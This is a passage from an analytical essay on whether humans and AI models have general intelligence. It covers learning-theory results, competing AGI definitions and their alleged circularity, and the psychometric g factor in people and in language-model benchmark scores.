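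For evolution, Ebtekar and colleagues describe an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those whose rule leaves it unchanged survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every rule was equally common at the start, the survivors' rules still give each of the 19 possible answers to a new number equally often. When the fourth day brings a new number, only one survivor in 19 will pass, the same proportion as on the first day, so three days of selection have not improved the population's survival rate on new numbers.

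The proof is sound, but it depends on that even start. Suppose that one creature in a thousand begins with the rule that leaves every number unchanged, and the rest have rules drawn evenly from all the possibilities. After three days, creatures with the unchanging rule make up about 87 per cent of the survivors, and about 88 per cent of all survivors pass the fourth test. Evolution needs some bias to begin with, but a slight one is enough, and physics and chemistry can provide it. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that no real population would start evenly, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

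### Simplicity or accessibility

Because simplicity depends on the language, Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards what is *accessible*. In their terms, a learner's "information vantage point" is everything it can already draw on. For a computer program, this includes the installed software, the stored files and the internet. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it from there. For example, you could give someone the text of *Hamlet* by sending the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line download command or, if they know the play by heart, just its title.

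They then give Solomonoff's method access to everything at the learner's vantage point, and prove that

$$\text{loss of the method} - \text{loss of a rival} \le I + c.$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the basic computer Ebtekar and colleagues use to define the method. A program containing next year's football results would easily beat the method at predicting them, but nobody can write that program now. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers.

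This is a good reason not to use a different method, since no accessible one would do much better. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee the method will predict well. If the world became unpredictable tomorrow, the method and every accessible alternative would fail.

The constant also matters when there isn't much data. If $c$ is 50 bits, the guarantee is useless for a series of 50 yes/no events. Someone who always says "fifty-fifty" loses exactly 50 bits on such a series, so they can't do more than 50 bits worse than anyone else. Choosing a suitable basic computer can make the constant small, but somebody still has to make that choice.

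The guarantee is also limited to loss measured in bits, which penalizes wrong predictions less when they are less confident. If we count right and wrong guesses instead, Putnam's trick of making each digit the opposite of the method's guess produces a sequence on which the method is always wrong. One of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would get at least half of that sequence right. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally. This is plausible, but it is the kind of assumption about the world that they had hoped to avoid.

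The biggest problem with applying the guarantee to human learning is that the method has unlimited time, so the guarantee doesn't show how broadly people can learn in the time they have. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a way to approximate the method, but the number of steps needed to compete with a fast program of $n$ bits can grow exponentially with $n$.

### Methods and the models they use

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a more modest conclusion that fits real learners better. They agree that every learner working from data alone has a bias that is unsuited to some tasks. But many standard methods take as input both the data and a *model*, which is a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying.

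The simplest such method is to choose whichever hypothesis has made the fewest mistakes so far. If there are $N$ hypotheses and $n$ examples, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

above that of the best hypothesis in the set. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.019, or two percentage points. This holds for any task, as long as the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. Now consider the opposite method, which chooses the hypothesis with the *most* mistakes. The same mathematics shows that it ends up close to the worst hypothesis in the set. So there is a good reason to prefer one method to the other, whatever the set contains.

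Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a *model-relative* justification. If you have reason to believe that your set of hypotheses contains a good one, you have reason to trust the method. The theorems still apply, because no manageable set contains a good hypothesis for every task. To justify your choice of set, you have to appeal to earlier learning, and eventually you face David Hume's problem of why the past should be any guide to the future.

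People often get their models from others. A medical student learns a list of possible diagnoses before seeing many patients, and an apprentice electrician learns which faults to check for. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the theorems don't cover reasoning that can't be fully formalized, which may include everyday human reasoning. But this doesn't make humans universal learners, since Putnam's argument still applies to anyone whose predictions are computable.

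One learner can still be broader than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which, for every learner, there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and in some others too. Suppose a learner never masters a particular sequence. We can build a new learner that predicts the next digit of this sequence for as long as the digits so far match it, and copies the old learner after any mismatch. The new learner masters the extra sequence. It also eventually masters everything that the old one did, because any other sequence must produce a mismatch at some point, though it may make some extra mistakes before then. We can repeat this as often as we like, and each new learner will be broader than the last, but none will master every sequence.

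Even the broadest learner needs biases, so finding that humans are born with some wouldn't show that they are narrow. Whether they are narrow depends on how many of the tasks we care about become easier to learn with those biases, and how many become impossible.

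## Is it circular to define general intelligence by human ability?

Most definitions of AGI require a system to do the tasks humans do, as well as humans do them. Goldfeder and colleagues call this circular, because humans then count as general no matter what they can or can't do.

### What each definition would count as success

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Programs that did most paid work better than people would qualify, even if they couldn't comfort a grieving friend. The range of tasks also changes over time, because when machines do a job cheaply, its price falls and it makes up a smaller share of valuable work. Using the wages of a particular year would prevent this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

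Hassabis's phrase, "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", leaves out money and physical work. It doesn't specify how well the system must perform or which humans it must match. A machine might only need to do every cognitive task a typical adult can do, or it might also need to prove theorems like a professional mathematician.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single pass mark with a series of levels. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. Below these is "Emerging AGI", which matches or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues place the 2023 ChatGPT at that level, and they think OpenAI's definition best matches "Virtuoso".

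They compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which greatly affects how it ranks. A program that knew three hundred words of Finnish would translate Finnish better than most of the world's adults, but worse than almost anyone who can read it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of mental test results. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 per cent of the score, and an AI that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

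| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

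Newer models have replaced both of these, so the scores are more useful for understanding how the definition works than for judging today's machines. The totals also depend on the equal weights. GPT-5 would score 100 per cent if all the weight were on mathematics and zero if it were all on storing memories.

These definitions are mainly about breadth of competence, although Hendrycks and colleagues test some kinds of learning, and Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a key requirement. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote from his 2015 book, instead requires an AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. A newborn baby would arguably meet Shanahan's definition, but it would not meet OpenAI's.

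Another criterion, which Chollet proposed in 2024, is that we will have AGI when nobody can create any more tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). A machine that did all the world's paid work would still not count as AGI if it couldn't do one kind of children's puzzle.

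Some tests based on human ability would exclude most humans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defines AGI as flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or better than a human's. His five suggested tests include writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbols, and very few people could do either.

### Not feasible, not consistent, not assessable

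Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition must describe something possible, be consistent, and let people measure progress. They reject all the definitions they list. The table gives their verdicts on those that refer to humans.

| Definition, and whom they credit | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
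| Doing pretty much any human cognitive task (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It covers only humans and only cognitive tasks |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (Morris and colleagues) | Not consistent | It covers only tasks with economic worth |
| Broad generality with performance at or above human levels (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | Finite resources can't produce such a system |
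| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's wording twice, with a different verdict each time. The verdicts don't contradict each other, because Goldfeder and colleagues explain that they give only one reason per row, even where a definition fails for several. But the credit to Morris and colleagues is a mistake. Morris and colleagues attribute the sentence to OpenAI, quote it as one of nine examples, and criticise it for leaving out abilities such as artistic creativity that may have no clear economic value.

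Goldfeder and colleagues' "not feasible" verdict is also hard to defend. To reach the Competent level, a system has to equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. A large office with an ordinary accountant, an ordinary translator, an ordinary chemist and so on could do that with finite resources. Goldfeder and colleagues give the same verdict on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, but that measure is a scale, so it can be useful even if nothing ever scores near the top.

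Calling the other definitions inconsistent assumes that human intelligence isn't general, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues set out to prove. Even if human intelligence isn't general, that only shows that the name "general intelligence" is misleading. A guinea pig isn't a pig and doesn't come from Guinea, but zoologists can define "guinea pig" consistently. A definition is inconsistent if nothing could meet all its conditions at once, and a machine could in principle equal an educated adult on ten sets of tests.

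Their point about assessment is better. Nobody can test a system on every job, and new jobs keep appearing. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem with products, so they choose a basket of goods, weight each item by how much people spend on it, and revise the basket regularly. OpenAI could do something similar with jobs, although somebody would have to choose which ones to include.

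### The metre and the bar

A definition is circular if you can't apply it without already understanding the term it defines. "General intelligence is what generally intelligent beings have" is circular. But suppose we define AGI as a machine that does at least as well as the median of a thousand named adults on five hundred named tests. That definition isn't circular, because an examiner who had never heard of general intelligence could apply it.

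The history of the metre shows how circularity can arise. In 1799 France adopted a platinum bar as the standard metre. The bar was supposed to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but the surveyors had misjudged the shape of the Earth, so the bar was about a fifth of a millimetre too short. The claim that the bar was a metre long was therefore false under the definition based on the Earth.

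Governments kept the length of the bar anyway. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the distance between two lines on a newer bar, made to match the old one. During those years, nobody could discover that the standard bar was longer or shorter than a metre. Measuring a table in metres was still not circular, because the table could turn out to be any length.

We can use humans as the standard for general intelligence or judge them by a separate criterion. If they are the standard, as a metal bar was for the metre in 1889, "humans have general intelligence" is true by definition and gives no information about how much they can learn. If the criterion is separate, as the size of the Earth was for the metre in 1799, the statement could be false. One such criterion is the ability to learn most of the tasks on a list drawn up without considering what people are good at. The reasoning becomes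 circular when someone uses humans as the standard and then presents their generality as a discovery.

The claim that an educated adult can do many kinds of things isn't circular, although Goldfeder and colleagues think it is. We can describe those things without mentioning humans and then check who can do them. The claim that humans can train for any task does become circular if "any task" is taken to mean "any task that humans can do", because it then means only that humans can learn whatever humans can learn.

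Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", without arguing for it. This is harmless as an explanation of where they got their standard. Their test also doesn't guarantee that humans pass. Its sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a pose called contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that psychologists didn't develop the theory behind the list of abilities to reach a verdict on AI, but that the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark are recent choices that need disclosing.

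People differ from one another, which makes them a worse standard than a metal bar in one respect. Majumdar objects that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning because people vary in education, culture and access to tools. He calls it a sociological comparison, not a definition. This is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but if we specify the people, the comparison has a definite answer, even though it is still sociological. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same instructions and tools to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties.

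The bar also had only one property that mattered, its length, whereas humans have many. If we point at a person and say "intelligent like that", it isn't clear whether we mean their ability to reason, learn quickly, control their hands or remember last week. Anyone who defines general intelligence by human ability has to specify which human traits count towards it and which are incidental.

### How people learned to measure temperature

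Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that a thermometer was accurate before there were accurate thermometers. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, for example, you have to know how hot it is, which requires a thermometer you already trust.

People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. Later they came to trust thermometers over touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

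In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he changed the density of the air, so he preferred those. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process of using an imperfect standard to build a better one *epistemic iteration*.

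So humans can be a starting point for measuring intelligence, as long as the human standard can be corrected.

A human judge's impression was a reasonable place to start in testing machine intelligence, but researchers have since found reasons to trust it less. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues said in 2023 that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

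Regnault's kind of check gives a less encouraging result. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition by which GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI. Four months later, four academics used another definition to argue that current language models had already reached AGI. The models had improved in between, but most of the disagreement was about the definition. Abilities are also more uneven in machines than they usually are in people. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

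Intelligence has no equivalent of Thomson's theory either. Legg and Hutter's formula is the closest attempt, but it can rank the same two agents differently depending on which programming language it uses. Psychologists do define general intelligence by how test scores vary together, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated the subject without this definition.

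Burnell and colleagues expect the human standard to need correcting, because they think it likely that some features of human cognition won't matter for artificial systems and that these systems will have abilities humans lack. Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to tell which human features don't matter. A scale based on human percentiles also has a ceiling. Two machines that outperform everyone in the sample both get the top score, however much their abilities differ. Judging temperature by touch has the same limitation, since nobody can compare two furnaces by hand, but people can compare them with thermometers.

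### Has AGI already arrived?

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Their Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares the language models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but engineers could program it for many purposes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had likewise achieved the key property, generality, and that later models would improve in other respects.

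Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but also wanted a minimum level of performance. They said the generality of a model that can write code or do mathematics but often makes mistakes isn't yet good enough. Both sides could have agreed on which answers the models got right and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in Nature, starting from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they considered. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it can win gold medals in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the highest, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues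 argued that leading language models had reached the first two levels and that the third was too much to require, since few humans reach it.

Their argument isn't circular, because they openly assume that humans have general intelligence rather than claiming to have discovered it. They set aside the view that nobody has it as too remote from most discussion of AI. Chen says that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. LeCun could accept that conditional claim and conclude that neither humans nor language models have general intelligence.

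Some replies questioned the article's consistency. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that an AGI would need a body. The authors argue that an alien without a body, communicating by radio, could still be intelligent. Story agrees, but says that if controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, the alien wouldn't have AGI as they define it. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds a bigger problem in the question itself.

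One could answer Story by saying that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for an exception. Either answer would be reasonable, but both show how much depends on the choice of tasks. Similarly, GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories matters a lot if that ability counts as a tenth of intelligence, but hardly at all if it counts as one task among thousands.

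Another dispute is whether general intelligence means breadth of competence or breadth of learning. Critics often point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a single year. This reply works for breadth of competence, but it fails for breadth of learning, because the time each player took matters a great deal if we want to know how easily they would learn a new game.

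The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, rejects judging intelligence by results. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks we attribute intelligence to other people because we have reason to believe they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. His objection also applies to definitions based on learning. If the table had an entry for every possible conversation history, its replies would improve as you taught it, so it would look like a fast learner.

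Maudlin therefore means something different by "intelligence" than Chen's group does, and more test results wouldn't settle their argument. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. That makes AGI much easier to test for but doesn't answer Maudlin's question.

### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They argue that the shared term gives a false impression of agreement and makes claims harder to refute. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks, the variety of the data and whether the tasks are new to the system. Researchers who promise a "general" system can also put off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve, a delay that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call *generality debt*.

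They also argue that a definition of AGI always involves values, even when it looks purely technical. Defining it by economic value, for example, assumes that paid work matters most. They cite reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This profit threshold is easier to check than the wording in OpenAI's charter, but a company could meet it with one very profitable narrow product.

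They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. For example, a hospital might want a program that detects a particular cancer earlier than its radiologists do, and it can test such a program without defining intelligence.

The alternative is to keep the term and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with progress here and admit that such efforts might succeed. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single purpose, and that this conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that a careful definition could remove the hopes and fears people attach to the words "general" and "intelligence".

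Disagreement about a word isn't enough reason to give it up. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves discuss the view that disagreement about "privacy" is useful, because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. Vague words also work well when the cases are clear. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but we can still describe people as bald. Chen and his co-authors say that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, although any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

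Morris and colleagues add that people use the idea of AGI to state goals, predictions and risks. A government that wants to prepare for machines that can do most office work needs a short name for them, and it can start preparing before anyone has settled the borderline cases.

So there is a good case for keeping "AGI" as a rough label, but a poor one for using it where money, law or a claim of success depends on the exact threshold. In those cases the speaker can instead describe the tasks, the people used for comparison and the level of performance, as in "Our system outperforms the median of 500 accountants on these 200 tasks." Without these details, readers learn very little from "We have achieved AGI."

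## What psychologists measure as general intelligence

Psychologists' definition of general intelligence comes from comparing people with one another. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and also tended to be better at telling musical notes apart.

The usual measure of such a tendency is a correlation, a number between -1 and 1. If two tests have a correlation of 1, people who score higher on one always score higher on the other. If it is 0, people who do well on one test do no better than average on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between different mental tests in humans at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman summarised these correlations with a single number for each person, which he called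 *g*.

### Extracting g from a table

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores have these correlations.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

We assume that each score is partly due to g and partly due to something that affects only that test. The correlation between a test and g is the test's *loading*, written $\lambda$. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. We can then work out the loading for vocabulary from three of the correlations:

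$$\lambda_V^2 = \frac{r_{VA}\, r_{VS}}{r_{AS}} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda_V = 0.8.$$

The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. If we calculate the vocabulary loading with digit memory in place of shape puzzles, we get 0.8 again. This agreement shows that one factor is enough to explain the table. Estimates from real data never agree this neatly, and psychologists usually find smaller factors beneath g for groups of similar tests.

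The squared loading, 0.64, is the *share of variance explained*. Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Among people with the same g, the variance of vocabulary scores would be 64 per cent smaller than among everyone tested. The squared loadings of all four tests average 43.5 per cent. Ilić and Gignac report that g usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in human test scores.

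### Differences between people

g describes how people differ, so it can't show how much people can do. If everyone in the world could suddenly answer ten more questions on every test, everyone would be more capable, but the correlations would stay the same. If everyone became exactly as able as Leonardo da Vinci, there would be no differences left to correlate and g would disappear.

Narrow systems can also have a strong g. If a factory made pocket calculators with chips of varying quality, the ones with bad chips would make more mistakes in addition, multiplication and square roots, so scores on all three would correlate strongly. Yet none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. Researchers have reported general factors in dogs, orangutans, deer and mice, but this does not show that a deer can learn as many things as a person.

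The way psychologists build tests makes g even less useful for measuring breadth. Test designers leave out questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because these don't show differences between people. They therefore exclude crossing a cluttered room, which nearly everyone can do, and packing shapes in four dimensions, which nobody can, though we would need to count both to find out how broad human abilities are.

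So g neither shows nor refutes that humans are general, whether "general" means breadth of competence, breadth of learning or universality. LeCun could accept that some people do better than others on every mental test and still say that all humans are specialists. If g turned out to be weak, Hassabis could still say that humans are general.

Gignac and Szodorai proposed in 2024 that "artificial general intelligence" should mean this pattern of correlations rather than a human level of ability. Their definition would match how psychologists use "general intelligence", but a group of very weak AI models would then have AGI if the models that scored higher on one test also tended to score higher on the others.

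### Why the scores rise and fall together

Spearman thought the correlations had a single cause, which he described as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested that the cause is the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network within it.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small processes, and each person has a good or bad version of each one, independently of the rest. A test uses some of these processes, and a person's score is the number of good ones among them. If vocabulary uses 6,400 processes and arithmetic uses 4,900, chosen at random, they will have about 3,136 in common. Their correlation will be

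$$\frac{3{,}136}{\sqrt{6{,}400 \times 4{,}900}} = 0.56,$$

exactly as in the table. If shape puzzles use 3,600 processes and digit memory uses 2,500, the other five correlations come out right too.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a modern version of this idea in 2016. They think that many kinds of tests need a limited set of processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind. Someone who loses track halfway through a problem will fail it whether it is about words or shapes, so weakness in these processes lowers scores on many tests. Kovacs and Conway regard g as a summary of this overlap, not as something that causes people to do well.

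Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of a maths lesson, for example, and learning maths teaches the child new words. Suppose that two abilities $x$ and $y$ settle at levels where

$$x = a + \tfrac{1}{4}y \quad \text{and} \quad y = b + \tfrac{1}{4}x,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are a person's separate talents for each. Even if $a$ and $b$ vary equally and have no correlation with each other, $x$ and $y$ will have a correlation of 0.47, which is about the human average.

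All of these explanations can produce the same table, so we can't use it to determine which is right. Studies that follow people over time are more useful. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported testing 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more on reasoning puzzles, and those who began better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. This fits the theory that abilities strengthen one another, although something the researchers didn't measure, such as better schooling, might have improved both.

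### What the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point and expected further research to extend the definition, though people often quote it as an admission that the subject is circular. If the remark is taken as a full definition, the tests can't be wrong about intelligence, just as the metre bar couldn't be wrong about the length of a metre when it defined the unit.

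One reply is that g doesn't depend much on which tests we use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which different sets of tests produced versions of g that correlated above 0.95. However, the psychologists who designed those tests had similar ideas about what to include.

More importantly, the scores predict things other than test scores. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined studies of more than 100,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades, which means intelligence accounts for about 29 per cent of the variance in grades. Grades depend partly on exams, which are themselves tests, so success at work is better evidence.

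Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced this to 0.31 in 2022, arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers can rate only the people they hire. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues estimated 0.22 from studies carried out this century. The estimated share of variance explained has therefore dropped from 26 per cent to about 5 per cent, though some researchers dispute the new corrections.

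Even a correlation of 0.22 is enough to show that the tests measure more than skill at taking tests. It doesn't show that humans are general, though. A test score may help an employer guess which of two applicants would be the better electrician, but it doesn't indicate how many other trades a person could learn.

### A general factor in AI models

The same methods work on AI models if we treat each model as a person taking the tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, law and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores.

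This is a stronger general factor than psychologists find in humans, partly because the tests were more reliable. A typical test had about 300 questions, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, since none involved spatial reasoning. But even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate with one another at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

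Ilić and Gignac also expected the tests to fall into four groups, based on the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues later used to define AGI, but the results didn't fit that structure. They found only one group of tests beneath the general factor, and it combined reading with specialised knowledge. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only *achievement*, what the models had learned from training.

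Other researchers have found more than one main factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between test scores across 29 models, but finds three separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. The number of factors depends partly on the tests, the models and the statistical method.

A strong general factor is no better evidence of breadth in machines than in people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard tests. They then gave ten models a game of opening boxes to find hidden tokens while trying not to reopen boxes known to be empty. On the hard version with pictures, 11 people who had to remember their own moves averaged 0.88 out of 1. Several models scored close to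 zero, even though they had a full record of their earlier moves. The pictures caused much of the difficulty, since GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description came with them.

### Size, time and training data

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so differences in size could produce a general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and correlated the prediction errors. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern. The remaining correlation is about as strong as the average correlation between tests given to humans.

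Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns let size influence the models' abilities and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, two large factors replaced it, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. But the S-shaped curve alone gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the split came from the curve, and allowing for size made little difference.

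Time has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, but warns that tests covering models from many years tend to correlate more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on the same five tests. The first *principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, explained 90 per cent of it. After he removed the upward trend over time, the first component still explained 77 per cent.

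These figures aren't directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6 per cent, because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. In the table of four human tests above, the first principal component explains 57 per cent of the variance, while g explains 43.5 per cent.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the component explaining less of the variance among newer models. It explained 92 per cent among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from the next six months. Among four models released after that, it explained 64 per cent on a set of four tests. Krakauer thinks developers all scaled up the same kind of model at first, then began to specialise in areas such as reasoning and coding.

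The samples are too small to show this. For a correlation of 0.73 between two tests across seven models, the usual formula gives a plausible range of about zero to 0.96 for the true value. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a growing pool, the component for the four tests never fell below 90 per cent.

The correlations could also fall without specialisation. If every model scores between 94 and 96 per cent on a test, most of the differences between them are due to luck, and luck on one test doesn't carry over to another. This is much like the population of Leonardos, where g vanishes because everyone is equally able.

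Krakauer also reports that the tests have an average correlation of -0.24 with each other once the general component is removed, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The negative average is not evidence of such a trade-off, because the calculation would give about -0.25 for any five tests that count roughly equally. Removing the general component is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The results for each model must then add up to zero, so a high score on one test has to be balanced by low scores on others.

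Training data is another possible explanation. Most language models learn from similar text taken from the internet, but the amount and quality of that text vary, and these differences can explain why some models do better than others. A developer who doubles the training text will usually add history, mathematics and computer code together, so the model's scores in all three will tend to rise.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor in AI. One deep ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. A weaker second factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest, is slight evidence for separate abilities. Models that score high on it tend to be good at carrying out tasks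 on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic has worked on.

The difference matters for breadth of learning. If there is one deep ability, a better model should also do better on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test that isn't in the training data correlate with the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they don't know what the training data contain. A developer could leave all chemistry out of the training data for several models, teach each of them the same short chemistry course, and see whether the models with the highest general scores learned the most.

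## What humans know or expect from birth

Looking at what people bring to learning may help us understand how many things they could learn, which correlations between test scores can't show. Within two or three years, and with little instruction, children learn to handle objects, find their way around and talk. Many psychologists think they can do this because humans evolved to have expectations about objects, agents and space.

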